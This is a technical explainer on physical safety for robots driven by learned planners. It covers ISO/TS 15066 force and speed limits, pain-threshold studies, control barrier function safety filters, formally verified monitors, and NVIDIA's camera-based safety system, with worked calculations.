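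Worst-case stopping times can also be much longer than those in the example. Universal Robots gives 1,250 milliseconds for the UR10, and in that time a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2 metres. If the whole robot can walk or drive towards the person, the designer has to include that movement too, and if the robot might fall over, add a term for the fall.

### From a tolerable force to a speed limit

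When contact is allowed, the designer starts from the greatest force F that a part of the body may experience and looks for the speed at which the arm would just produce it. ISO/TS 15066 models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass, m_R, stands for the robot and the other, m_H, for the body part. The spring stands for the soft tissue, with stiffness k. Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation:

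1. The robot hits the body part, which is at rest, at speed v. Its kinetic energy is ½ m_R v².
2. The tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is m_R v/(m_R + m_H).
3. The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before. The difference is ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H) is called the reduced mass. This energy is now in the compressed tissue.
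4. A spring compressed by a force F stores the energy F²/(2k).
5. Setting the two energies equal gives the speed limit:

v = F/√(μk)

The force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, so the limit does not depend on whether the robot bounces off afterwards. The specification's derivation assumes that the robot does not bounce, but Zanella and colleagues show that the limit is the same if it does.

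ISO/TS 15066 calculates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the whole payload. It gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a force limit of 140 N, which doubles to 280 N for brief contact. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg payload has an effective mass of 15 kg. The reduced mass of the arm and chest is then 10.9 kg, and the speed limit is 0.54 m/s. With a 15 kg payload, the arm's effective mass is 25 kg, the reduced mass rises to 15.4 kg and the speed limit falls to 0.45 m/s.

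The safety controller therefore needs the weight of whatever the robot is holding. If it is set for 5 kg when the arm is carrying 15 kg, it will allow 0.54 m/s, and a collision at that speed would produce about 330 N on the chest instead of 280 N. ABB's weight check does not cover unfamiliar objects, so for a planner that picks them up, the simplest solution is to set the limit for the heaviest object the arm can lift. In this example, that would reduce the arm's speed by 16% when it carries the lighter load, which seems acceptable.

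The half-mass rule is an approximation, because the mass a person would feel in a collision depends on the robot arm's posture and the direction of the blow, much as a push from a straight arm feels heavier than one from a bent arm. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the rule often slowed the robot unnecessarily but in some postures missed effects that could be dangerous. An engineer can check the postures that a fixed program uses, but nobody knows in advance which postures a learned planner will produce.

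The v in the formula is the relative speed of the robot and the person. By this formula, someone who walks into a motionless arm at 1.6 m/s would experience about three times the permitted force on the chest, which no limit on the robot's speed can prevent.

### Clamped and free contact

ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the robot strikes a body part that can recoil or pull away, according to the definition reproduced by the standards site Certifico. In quasi-static contact, the robot presses a body part against something, such as a table, and the force lasts. Tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one, so the force limit is twice as high for contact lasting less than half a second.

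A hand clamped against a table cannot move away when the arm hits it, so the tissue has to absorb all the robot's energy. In the formula, the effective mass of the body part becomes infinite, so the reduced mass equals the mass of the robot. Zanella and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for clamping but doesn't adjust the masses in this way, and they recommend doing both.

The table below applies their recommendation to the same arm with its 5 kg payload, using the forces, stiffnesses and masses from ISO/TS 15066.

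| Body region | Force limit, clamped | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit, free | Speed limit, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.20 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.54 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.67 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 50 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.56 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
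| Lower leg | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.30 m/s | 0.14 m/s |

The leg's effective mass is that of the whole body, because someone standing on a leg cannot easily pull it back. The speed limits for free and trapped contact differ most for the hand. An arm that could safely knock a free hand aside at 1.35 m/s would have to move at a tenth of that speed if it might trap the hand. The designer would have to use the lower limit for the worker reaching into a bin, because the arm could press the worker's hand against the wall.

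The payload also matters more when clamping is possible. Raising it from 5 to 15 kg lowers all the clamped limits by 23% but hardly changes the limit for a free hand, because the hand is so light that it moves away from either load.

The definitions do not clearly cover an arm that strikes a trapped hand and springs back within a few hundredths of a second, because the contact is clamped but also very short. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how different readings of the specification affect risk assessment, finds the definitions inconsistent for this case and describes four interpretations. The choice between them can double the permitted speed. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applies the 280 N limit to the first half-second of a blow to the hand and arrives at 0.26 m/s for a UR10e and 0.32 m/s for a KUKA iiwa, both without a payload. These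 speeds are close to what the formula gives for a hand that cannot recoil. A designer who applied the 140 N limit from the start of contact would have to halve them.

ISO/TS 15066 has stricter rules for the head. It lists limits of 130 N for the forehead and 65 N for the face, doesn't allow them to be doubled for brief contact, and requires designers to prevent contact with the head wherever reasonably practicable. One good reason is that the limits are based on pain, which is a poor guide to brain injury. Zanella and colleagues describe a separate measure for head impacts, which estimates the risk of concussion from the power of the blow. The eyes and the thin bone at the temple are also easily injured. If an arm works at head height, a speed limit that protects the chest is therefore not enough, and the designer needs another safeguard, such as a boundary that keeps the arm below the shoulders.

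A designer can also combine the distance and contact rules. In the examples above, the arm would follow the distance rule, slowing to 0.54 m/s by the time the person was about 0.97 metres away. It could then continue at that speed, since a blow to the chest would be within the contact limit. The arm would no longer have to stop every time someone came near, as long as it could not trap anyone or reach a head.

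### The Mainz pain study

In the early 2010s, nobody had systematically measured how much pressure causes pain at different points on the body. *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014), the final report of a University of Mainz study paid for by Germany's accident insurers, describes such measurements on 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66. Of the 100, 57 were men and 40 worked in the metal industry.

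A machine pressed a square probe of about 1.9 cm², with rounded edges, against 29 points on the body. The force rose by 5 newtons per second, or 2 newtons per second at the temple, jaw muscle and neck muscle. Participants pressed a button as soon as the pressure became painful, and the probe withdrew. The researchers measured each point three times and recorded the total force and, with a thin sensor film on the probe, the highest local pressure.

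Pain thresholds varied widely between people. The median was 58 N at the pad of the index finger, but a tenth of the participants felt pain there at 35 N or less and another tenth only at 102 N or more. The median at the jaw muscle was 15 N. Women had lower thresholds than men, and metalworkers tended to have higher ones than other participants. Age made little difference. In 12,047 measurements, the researchers found 16 slight bruises, none of them after the first measurement at a point. They concluded that the pain threshold is a safe limit for clamping in healthy people.

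The study increased the force slowly, so its results apply to clamping but not to impacts. The researchers excluded the eyes and larynx because of the medical risk, and warned that the results may not apply to people who are ill. Some people declined to take part because they were afraid of pain. The researchers considered their absence acceptable in a study of industrial workers, but it would matter more for a robot in a home or hospital.

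It is also unclear how much of ISO/TS 15066 rests on this study. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* states that both the force and the pressure limits from Mainz went into the specification. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) write in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* that the Mainz data support only the pressure limits for clamping by fairly small, hard surfaces, and that the force limits were preliminary estimates from older literature. Their account fits the numbers better, because the specification allows 140 N on a clamped hand, well above the 102 N at which 90% of the Mainz participants had already felt pain in a fingertip. The 140 N limit for the chest in the worked example is therefore probably one of the preliminary values.

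### Newer measurements of pain

Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people at 28 points on the body to provide better values. They used a pressing machine for clamping and a pendulum for blows. The pendulum weighed 6.5 or 16.5 kg, roughly the range of masses a person would feel in a collision with a robot arm. The researchers raised its speed in steps of 0.05 m/s, or 0.01 m/s for the head, until the participant said the last blow had hurt. For blunt contact, both machines had a foam-covered tip 30 mm wide.

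The next table compares their proposed limits for blunt, brief contact with those of ISO/TS 15066 and shows the resulting speed limits for the same arm with a 5 kg payload.

| Point on the body | Force limit, ISO/TS 15066 | Force limit, Behrens and colleagues | Speed limit, ISO/TS 15066 | Speed limit, Behrens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breastbone | 280 N | 110 N | 0.54 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
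| Abdominal muscle | 220 N | 90 N | 0.67 m/s | 0.27 m/s |
| Forearm muscle | 320 N | 170 N | 1.20 m/s | 0.64 m/s |
| Back of the hand | 280 N | 250 N | 1.35 m/s | 1.20 m/s |
| Thigh muscle | 440 N | 200 N | 0.56 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Shin | 260 N | 260 N | 0.30 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

The old limits are close to the new ones for the hand and the shin, but more than twice as high for the trunk and the thigh. Doubling the limit for brief contact is about right on average. For blunt contact, the new limits for blows are 1.8 times those for clamping, though the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.7 between points on the body.

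A contact exactly at the new limits would still hurt about three people in four, because these limits, like the specification's pressure limits, use the 75th percentile of pain thresholds. None of the 112 participants was injured, and Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at roughly three times the force at which pain starts. By that estimate, a blow of 280 N to the chest would hurt most people but probably leave no bruise. The 330 N blow from an arm whose payload the controller had underestimated would be right at the threshold for bruising.

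*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* also found that pain began below the ISO/TS 15066 limits, and that participants reached the most pain they could bear above those limits. Very few of the participants who reached that point had even minor bruises. The existing limits therefore seem to protect healthy adults from injury reasonably well, but it is misleading to describe them as the "onset of pain".

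The Mainz pressure values are more doubtful. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz procedure with the same probe on eleven people and found much lower pressures. At the abdominal muscle, the 90th percentile was 49 N/cm², compared with 335 N/cm² in Mainz. They argue that the Mainz figure can't be right because it would imply a total force of about 335 N, and the Mainz participants felt pain there at about 36 N. A very high pressure under one corner of the probe would add little to the total force, which weakens this argument. However, the sensor film did not reach the corners, so the Mainz team had to estimate the pressure there, and an error in that estimate could explain the difference. If the Mainz values are too high, the pressure limits based on them are too lenient.

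The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 still kept the old limits. Slower robots do less work. Behrens and colleagues themselves ask whether limits based on pain are too cautious, and suggest considering limits based on slight injury instead. No measurement can settle whether to choose a robot that may hurt people slightly or one that may be too slow to be worth buying.

### Measuring force and pressure on a real robot

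Because the speed formula relies on rough values for mass and stiffness, designers also measure contact force and pressure on the finished installation. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-2 now includes guidance on the measuring devices, including their springs and damping. A typical device has a force sensor behind a spring as stiff as the body region it represents, covered by a soft pad that stands in for skin and a pressure-sensitive film. The tester places it where the robot could hit someone and lets the arm run into it. The highest force in the first half-second must stay below the limit for brief contact, and the force after that must stay below the limit for clamping. The formula does not cover this later force, which depends on how hard the motors keep pushing and how soon the safety controller stops them.

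How the tester mounts the device affects the result. A device bolted to a table represents a clamped body part. The device in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* had a mass of 5.3 kg when free to move, far more than the 0.6 kg that ISO/TS 15066 gives for a hand. By the two-mass formula, the 15 kg arm would produce about 2.6 times as much force on this device as on a free hand. This overestimate is on the safe side, but it could lead a designer to slow the arm more than necessary.

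A contact must stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. Pressure is force divided by contact area, so a force that is harmless from a padded arm can injure someone when it comes from the edge of a gripper. Muttray and colleagues report that some companies rounded the edges of their tools after hearing the first results from Mainz.

For a robot with a fixed program, the tester can pick the few places where the arm passes close to a person. A learned planner has no fixed path, so the tester has to find the worst case the safety controller would allow, combining the highest speed, the heaviest payload and the least favourable posture. The payload's shape is harder to account for, because if the robot picks up a screwdriver, the contact area may shrink to a fraction of a square centimetre without affecting any of the checks the safety controller makes against its speed, force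 and position limits.

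## The case for correcting the planner's commands instead of stopping the robot

When a planner's command would bring an arm too close to someone, often only part of the command is dangerous, but stopping the robot discards all of it. Many control theorists, and firms that sell their methods, prefer a safety filter, software that changes the planner's command as little as needed to keep the robot within a safe set of states. The standard reference is a 2017 paper by Aaron Ames of Caltech and three colleagues. In a talk abstract for MIT LIDS, Ames describes such filters as wrappers that work in real time, even around learned components whose workings nobody can inspect.

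3Laws is one of those firms. Its chief executive, Andrew Singletary, argues in Electronic Design's *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (2025) that abrupt stops hold up production and can damage equipment. He says they also slow development, because an independent stop ends a test without showing engineers what the planner got wrong, while a filter keeps the robot running and can report what the planner commanded. As an example, he cites the X-62A, a test aircraft on which the US Air Force Test Pilot School put 3Laws' software in 2024. The software kept pilots within limits on altitude, area and G-force.

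In *Rethinking robotic safety*, the company's chief operating officer, Sharif (2026), adds that a fence made sense when a robot did the same job for years, but a robot that keeps changing tasks needs a "virtual, programmable cage" that changes with it. Both men sell the approach they recommend, but the mathematics behind it is public.

### Control barrier functions

The filter needs a number for how far the robot is from danger. Engineers write it h(x), where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings, such as positions and speeds. They choose h to be positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it, so the safe set is all states with h(x) ≥ 0. For an arm near a person, h could be the distance between them minus the minimum allowed distance.

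To keep h from becoming negative, the filter limits how fast it may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays in it. If something unexpected pushes h below zero, the same condition requires h to rise again. The function h is a control barrier function only if the robot always has at least one command that satisfies the condition.

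For most robots, dh/dt depends linearly on the command u. The filter can then find the nearest allowed command by solving a small optimisation problem at every control step:

minimise ‖u − u_planner‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

If the planner's command satisfies the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter removes only the part that violates the condition. Suppose the planner commands 0.5 m/s towards a person's hand and 0.3 m/s sideways, but the condition allows only 0.2 m/s towards the hand. The filter reduces the speed towards the hand to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the arm curves away and keeps working.

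### A braking example

Take the arm from the earlier Simplex example, which moves towards a wall at speed v and can brake at up to a = 5 m/s². It is safe as long as its distance d from the wall exceeds its stopping distance, which suggests

h = d − v²/(2a)

The command u is the arm's acceleration towards the wall. The distance shrinks at the rate v, and the stopping distance grows at the rate vu/a, so dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives the highest acceleration the filter allows:

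u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

The table shows the result for an arm moving at 1 m/s with γ = 5 per second. Its stopping distance is 10 centimetres.

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 40 cm | 5 m/s² | The planner may speed the arm up |
| 30 cm | 20 cm | 0 | The arm may hold its speed |
| 20 cm | 10 cm | −2.5 m/s² | The arm must brake at half strength |
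| 10 cm | 0 | −5 m/s² | The arm must brake at full strength |

The Simplex decision module did not intervene until the arm was 12 centimetres from the wall, and then it braked as hard as it could. The filter brakes earlier and more gently, and γ sets how much. With γ = 10, the arm could hold 1 m/s until it was 20 centimetres from the wall.

The proof that h stays positive applies only to the h the filter calculates. If a camera overestimates the distance to the wall by 5 centimetres and the planner keeps commanding 1 m/s, the arm will satisfy the condition throughout and still hit the wall at more than 0.3 m/s.

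### Parma and colleagues' comparison with the distance rule

In June 2026, Parma and colleagues published one of the more direct tests of the productivity claim. They hung a UR10e arm from the ceiling and gave it a continuous pick-and-place task. A stereo camera tracked 18 points on a person's body, and a combined radar and camera sensor checked the person's position. At each control step, 500 times per second, the filter predicted how close the person and the arm would come if the arm braked immediately, assuming the person's acceleration stayed constant. It defined h as that predicted distance minus 0.25 metres.

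The baseline kept the arm on its programmed path and used the standard distance formula to slow or halt it as the person approached. Method I used the barrier condition to correct the arm's acceleration but did not limit how far the arm could stray from its path. Method II could also slow the arm's progress along the path, and it limited how far each joint could deviate. The lap counts come from simulations of 15,000 seconds each, which used the same recording of a person's movements for all three controllers.

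| | Distance rule | Method I | Method II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Waypoints reached | 100% | 62.9% | 92.9% |
| Mean speed, as a fraction of the programmed speed | 0.15 | not applicable | 0.81 |
| Mean path error in simulation | not applicable | 3.8 cm | 1.4 cm |
| Mean path error on the real arm | not applicable | 2.3 cm | 1.1 cm |

The arm took about six minutes per lap under the distance rule, compared with 19 seconds under Method II. It was faster still under Method I, but it missed more than a third of its waypoints, and in a pick-and-place task a missed waypoint can mean a part left behind. Under Method I, the arm also swung into the operator's workspace while avoiding the operator, which a person there might find harder to anticipate than an arm that halts.

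These results support the claim that stopping can waste most of a robot's time, though the loss is probably smaller than the lap counts suggest. Method II completed 19 times as many laps as the baseline, but its mean speed was only about five times as high. At 15% of the programmed speed, the baseline should have completed nearly 150 laps.

The baseline was also at a disadvantage because it assumed that the person was always walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, while the two filters used the person's measured motion. A distance rule that used the measured speed would have halted the arm less often. In *An experimental evaluation of robot stopping approaches for improving fluency*, 27 volunteers repeatedly walked into the workspace of a Franka arm, and people and robot worked together more fluently when the controller resized its safety zones as they moved. Some of the lost time therefore comes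 from crude stopping rules, and a better rule could recover it without steering the arm off its path.

The time lost to stops also depends on how often people come near the robot. A filter saves little time where people rarely approach, and far more where someone works beside the robot all day.

### When no command is safe

Sometimes the optimisation problem has no solution, for instance when a person suddenly moves towards the arm faster than it can retreat. The filter of Parma and colleagues then falls back on stopping. It brakes the arm as hard as the motors allow, even if the arm has to leave the permitted corridor around its path. The arm resumes only after it has returned to the corridor.

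The solver can also run out of time. It missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about once every eight minutes at 500 cycles per second, and the arm repeated its previous command. A single repeated command lasts only 2 milliseconds and rarely matters, but a certified controller would still need a stated limit on how many can occur in a row.

In the test on the real arm, h was sometimes negative while the arm was still moving towards the person. The arm couldn't reverse instantly, and the person's motion had changed faster than the filter estimated. In those moments no command within the motors' limits satisfied the condition, so strictly speaking h was not a control barrier function for that arm and person. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing the 0.25-metre allowance. That would help, but it would give up some of the productivity the filter had gained.

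The more constraints a filter has to satisfy at once, the more often they conflict. Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Safety*, treats such conflicts as unavoidable for a humanoid with many body parts near many obstacles, and proposes a method for choosing a command when none satisfies every constraint.

### Filters over vision-language-action models

Two papers from September 2026 add safety filters to π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, without retraining it. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and the hazard in a sixth. A language model names the hazard at the start of the task, a detector finds it in the camera image, and the filter follows it by tracking a few points from frame to frame.

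Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, built h from a three-dimensional map of occupied space. They solved an equation whose solution is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in the free space between obstacles. They then checked the barrier condition at points all over the arm and on whatever it was holding. Because h covers every mapped obstacle, nobody has to pick out one hazard in advance.

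Both teams used simulated tabletop tasks with an obstacle near the target or in the arm's way.

| | Agarwal, planner alone | Agarwal, with filter | Wilkinson and colleagues, planner alone | Wilkinson and colleagues, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a collision | 65.6% | 27.3% | 76.9% | 8.8% |
| Tasks completed | 62.9% | 61.4% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Tasks completed without a collision | 29.4% | 50.4% | 18.3% | 52.1% |

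The two pairs of columns aren't directly comparable, because Agarwal's hazards mostly moved and the collision criteria differed. Agarwal counted a collision whenever the hazard shifted by more than a millimetre. The share of episodes in which the arm touched the hazard fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. On a small physical arm, the filter reduced episodes with a touch from 11 to 3 out of 16, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11.

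This is a large improvement for software that anyone can add to an existing planner, and on average it reduced task completion little or not at all. It still falls far short of what machine safety requires. A robot doing 60 such tasks an hour with an 8.8% collision rate would hit something about five times an hour, whereas PL d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. The benchmarks are deliberately crowded and most of those collisions would only knock over a bottle, but no plausible adjustment for these factors would close the gap.

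Better cameras would not prevent all the collisions. In one of Agarwal's conditions, the collision rate was 46.0% without the filter and 22.4% with it, and it was still 18.4% when the filter received the hazard's exact shape and motion. The filter did not protect the elbow and upper arm, and it only approximated how the arm's links would move. When the optimisation had no solution, the robot carried out the planner's original command instead of braking. Agarwal acknowledges this and treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

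Wilkinson and colleagues do claim a guarantee, provided the map never shows an obstacle as smaller than it is. They tested the system on a real Franka arm, building the map from two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, and h stayed positive throughout a trial in which a person repeatedly reached into the workspace. Because a robot has to touch the object it picks up, the system erases that object from the map, using a box that a trained detector draws around it. If a worker's hand were inside that box, the system might erase the hand as well.

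### Corrections that confuse the planner

The averages don't show that Wilkinson and colleagues' filter reduced the success rate in one group of tasks from 49.5% to 39.0%. In those tasks, the planner kept commanding the arm to grasp an object, and the filter kept the arm away from it. They also tested a filter that guards only the gripper. With that filter, the robot had about three times as many collisions overall but completed 68.1% of all tasks, compared with 55.5% with their own filter.

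*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) gives a more general explanation. A learned planner imitates demonstrations, and a filter that pushes the arm sideways can put it in a position absent from those demonstrations, where the planner's next commands are poor. The paper proposes a filter that keeps the planned path and only slows the arm along it. In simulation, this filter had a 51% higher success rate than one based on a control barrier function. On real robots, the success rate was about 80% with or without the slowing filter, but the unfiltered robots spent 56% of the time in an unsafe state, while the filtered ones never entered one.

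Mobile robots have a similar problem. A tutorial for Nav2, an open-source navigation package, explains how to add 3Laws' Supervisor software to a robot. It warns that a planner that follows a fixed path will keep steering back towards the obstacle that Supervisor is steering around, until the robot stops. The tutorial, which 3Laws sponsored, therefore recommends a planner that can find a new route.

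These findings are a reason to correct the timing of a learned planner's movements rather than their direction. Changing the timing is also much closer to what an ordinary safety controller does, since it can already slow an arm down. Changing direction is still useful when someone is walking towards the robot and slowing down would leave it in their way.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

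The software must be correct as well as the mathematics. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a safety monitor written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check proofs about the program. The monitor is simpler than a filter. It compares the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force and an emergency signal with set thresholds, then assigns one of four risk levels. Each level leads to one action: continue, reduce speed, make a protective stop or make an emergency stop.

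Rashid proved three main theorems, which hold for every possible input and every choice of thresholds:

- The monitor never selects an action that its policy forbids at the current risk level.
- It lets the robot continue unrestricted only if the risk level is "safe".
- It always selects the mildest action the policy permits, which corresponds to a filter's smallest correction.

The proofs are short because the program is little more than a table. They are valuable because they apply to the code that runs. In most projects, engineers verify a model, and a programmer then writes the software by hand and may introduce an error.

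The proofs don't check whether the thresholds are safe. If someone enters a stop distance of 5 centimetres or a force limit of 1,000 newtons, all three theorems remain true, but the robot can still break a worker's arm. The proofs don't cover sensing errors either. If the camera misses the worker at the bin, the monitor correctly applies its rules to data that shows nobody there. The monitor also checks each moment separately, so the proofs don't show that the robot will stop in time. Rashid ran the monitor on seven example states and has not yet connected it to a robot or a live sensor.

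One of the seven shows how much the response depends on the policy. When a robot exceeds its speed limit while a person is at a safe distance, the monitor orders it to slow down, whereas the UR20's safety system would stop the arm. The proofs can't settle which response is right, since each follows its own system's rules.

### Sharing a computer with the planner

Robotics 24/7's *MODEX 2026* calls 3Laws' Supervisor "an independent safety layer" and places it between the navigation software and the low-level controllers. The phrase describes Supervisor's place in the chain of commands. In Nav2's tutorial, the user installs it as a program on the robot's ordinary operating system. Agarwal's filter shares a laptop processor with the planner, so one crash could disable both.

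The sensors can be ordinary too. For cheap laser scanners, the tutorial suggests turning off a check on the number of readings and treating a missing reading as empty space. That keeps the robot moving when the scanner drops a few points, whereas a certified scanner would have to stop the robot for the same fault.

### Planners that rely on the filter

The filters for π0.5 were added to a finished planner. Developers who train planners by trial and error often include the filter from the start. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that doing so eliminated violations during training and improved final performance, because the planner learned to work with the filter's corrections. In *FAITH* (2026), the planner's reward contains no safety term, so safety affects its training only through the filter.

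A planner trained with a safety filter can be dangerous without it. The filter replaces reckless commands with harmless ones, so the planner gets the same reward for both and the reward doesn't teach it to avoid the reckless ones. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) measured this effect in a simulation with three moving agents and four obstacles. With the filter removed, agents trained with one common algorithm collided in 98.3% of episodes, compared with 8.0% for another algorithm, so this reliance is not inevitable. The paper's remedy, training the planner to reproduce the filter's corrections, eliminated collisions in the original setting, but with 16 agents they occurred in 2% to 13% of episodes.

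Defenders answer that nobody should remove the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a planner trained behind a filter eventually performs as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. The proof requires a filter that prevents every violation, interferes no more than necessary and stays in place after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment.

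This argument is sound for performance, but the approach reduces safety because the planner no longer provides any protection of its own when the filter fails. It also makes the planner depend on the filter, so an engineer who later replaces the filter with a stricter one, or moves it to a different arm, may have to retrain the planner.

### A filter under a certified stop

The best reply to most of these objections is to have the filter correct the planner's commands and a separate safety controller stop the robot if the filter fails. The filter then needs no performance level, for the same reason ordinary motion software needs none. Nav2's tutorial recommends combining the Supervisor with safety-rated systems, and notes that users can give the Supervisor the boundaries of their stop zones so that it steers the robot clear of them where possible. The stop has to be a real safety function,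 though. The *Nav2 Collision Monitor*, a free ROS program that stops a robot when something enters a set zone, carries a warning that it runs on the ordinary processor and provides no hard real-time safety certification.

Advocates of layering seldom mention that if the safety controller enforces the standard distance formula, the filtered arm has to obey it too, however well the filter predicts the person's movements. Method II would then lose much of its advantage over the baseline, and the remaining advantage would come from steering away from people before they trigger a stop.

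To keep more of the advantage, the designer has to loosen the certified layer without making it unsafe. The safety controller could, for example, enforce the contact limits at close range while the filter tries to prevent contact. But where the arm could clamp a hand, those limits are so low that the filter can allow only slow motion.

The other option is to give the safety controller better information, so that it no longer has to assume that everyone is walking straight at the robot. Sharif favours arrays of varied, cheaper sensors over expensive certified ones, with engineers validating the whole system and a predictable "safety kernel" making the final decision. That kernel would need data on where people are and how they are moving, and cameras whose images are processed by trained models are best able to provide it.

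## The case for letting trained perception take part in safety

A certified laser scanner measures the distance to whatever its beam hits, but it cannot distinguish a person from a box. This hardly matters in a fixed cell, because little besides people enters the protected zone. A warehouse robot moves among shelves, pallets and other machines all day, and a scanner that treats each of them as a possible person will keep stopping it. Shrinking the zone would prevent many of those stops, but the scanner would then detect people later.

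The chipmaker NVIDIA and the robot maker Agility Robotics therefore want the safety function to include trained perception, meaning models that find people in sensor data such as camera images. They would add checks on these models, and in NVIDIA's design a simple program on a separate processor makes the final decision. The planner would stay outside the safety function. NVIDIA argues that traditional safety methods no longer work once robots operate outside cages. It sells the computers that run these models, so it would benefit if safety engineers accepted this argument.

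How good the model has to be depends on what its output can do. If a camera system can only trigger extra stops, the robot is as safe as it was without the camera even when the model misses someone, because the scanner still works. If the camera system can cancel a stop or replaces a fence, a person it misses may have no protection.

### NVIDIA Halos for Robotics

NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics on 22 June 2026, extending its safety work on self-driving cars. Its computer, IGX Thor, runs the trained models on a graphics processor and 14 general-purpose cores. It also contains a Functional Safety Island, a small processor with its own power, clock, inputs and outputs. These separate resources do not settle whether a processor on the same chip as the models can be independent of them.

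NVIDIA describes the island as capable of SIL 3. That rating concerns faults in the electronics and mistakes in their design, and does not measure how often a model on the main processors fails to detect a person.

The operating software, Halos Core, comes in two versions. One uses Linux alone. The other adds QNX, a real-time operating system with a long record in certified products, and runs Linux and QNX in separate virtual machines so that problems in the AI software do not spread to the safety software.

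On top of this, NVIDIA offers an open-source set of programs called the Outside-In Safety Blueprint, which watches robots through cameras mounted around the building. NVIDIA divides the work into four steps:

1. The perception pipeline detects and tracks people and vehicles across all the cameras. It turns their positions into events, such as a person entering a marked region or a forklift crossing a line at a doorway.
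2. The Safety AI Monitor checks whether the images are good enough to rely on. It looks for blocked cameras, lost connections, damaged images and scenes unlike the training data, for instance after someone has dimmed the lights.
3. The Safety Event Integrator combines events from several cameras. It forwards only events that meet a high confidence threshold, and discards those whose timestamps are too old.
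4. The Safety Decision Maker runs on the safety island. It is a finite state machine, a program with a short list of states and fixed rules for moving between them. It can stop a robot, change its speed or temporarily switch off the robot's own protection.

Engineers can check every state and rule in the fourth step, much as they would for an ordinary safety controller. They cannot check the perception pipeline this thoroughly, so the two steps in between have to catch its errors.

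The third step needs particular care because both of its filters can reduce safety. A high confidence threshold reduces false alarms, but it also makes the system ignore a person's arrival when the model is only fairly sure of it. Discarding old events means that if the network delays the only message about a worker's arrival, the state machine never receives it.

A designer can avoid much of this by reversing the logic, so that the robot slows down or stops unless it keeps receiving recent messages confirming that the region is empty. NVIDIA lets developers customise the fusion, the staleness checks and the decision rules, so the quality of the protection will vary between installations.

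### Switching off a forklift's own protection

NVIDIA's worked example is an automated forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. Outside cameras watch the loading area and a virtual line across the trailer's entrance. When the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, the state machine mutes (temporarily switches off) the forklift's onboard protection, and the forklift works at full efficiency. When a worker steps into the loading area, the state machine turns the protection back on. It does the same if the monitor reports a degraded image, for instance when steam obscures a camera.

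TÜV Rheinland has inspected this safety concept. Inspecting a concept is an early step, and each real installation would still need its own validation.

Factories have long muted light curtains to let pallets through, using sensors that recognise an object of known size and speed. In the forklift example, the cameras must instead establish that no person is there, which means detecting anyone present, even a worker who is crouching or half hidden behind a pallet.

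The system also has to recognise a worker early enough for the forklift to stop. Suppose it takes 0.5 seconds to recognise the worker and restore the protection, and the forklift, which is backing out at 1 m/s, then takes 1.5 seconds to brake to a stop. In those 2 seconds, the worker walks 3.2 metres and the forklift travels 1.25 metres. The edge of the watched region therefore has to be about 4.5 metres from the forklift, even if the forklift's own sensors see the worker as soon as they are switched back on.

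NVIDIA describes the rule as applying to people in the loading area. A worker already inside the trailer is not in that area, but is closest to the forklift. To account for that worker, the cameras would have to see into the trailer, or the software would have to count everyone who goes in and comes out.

While the protection is muted, the whole chain from the camera lens to the state machine has to be as reliable as the function it replaces. If that function needs PL d, it may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours. Suppose a worker enters the loading area once an hour during muting and the model misses one arrival in 10,000. The system would then fail to protect someone about once in 10,000 hours, a hundred times too often. The comparison is rough because PFH measures failures of parts, not misread images, but a detector would have to miss far fewer arrivals to close a gap that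 large.

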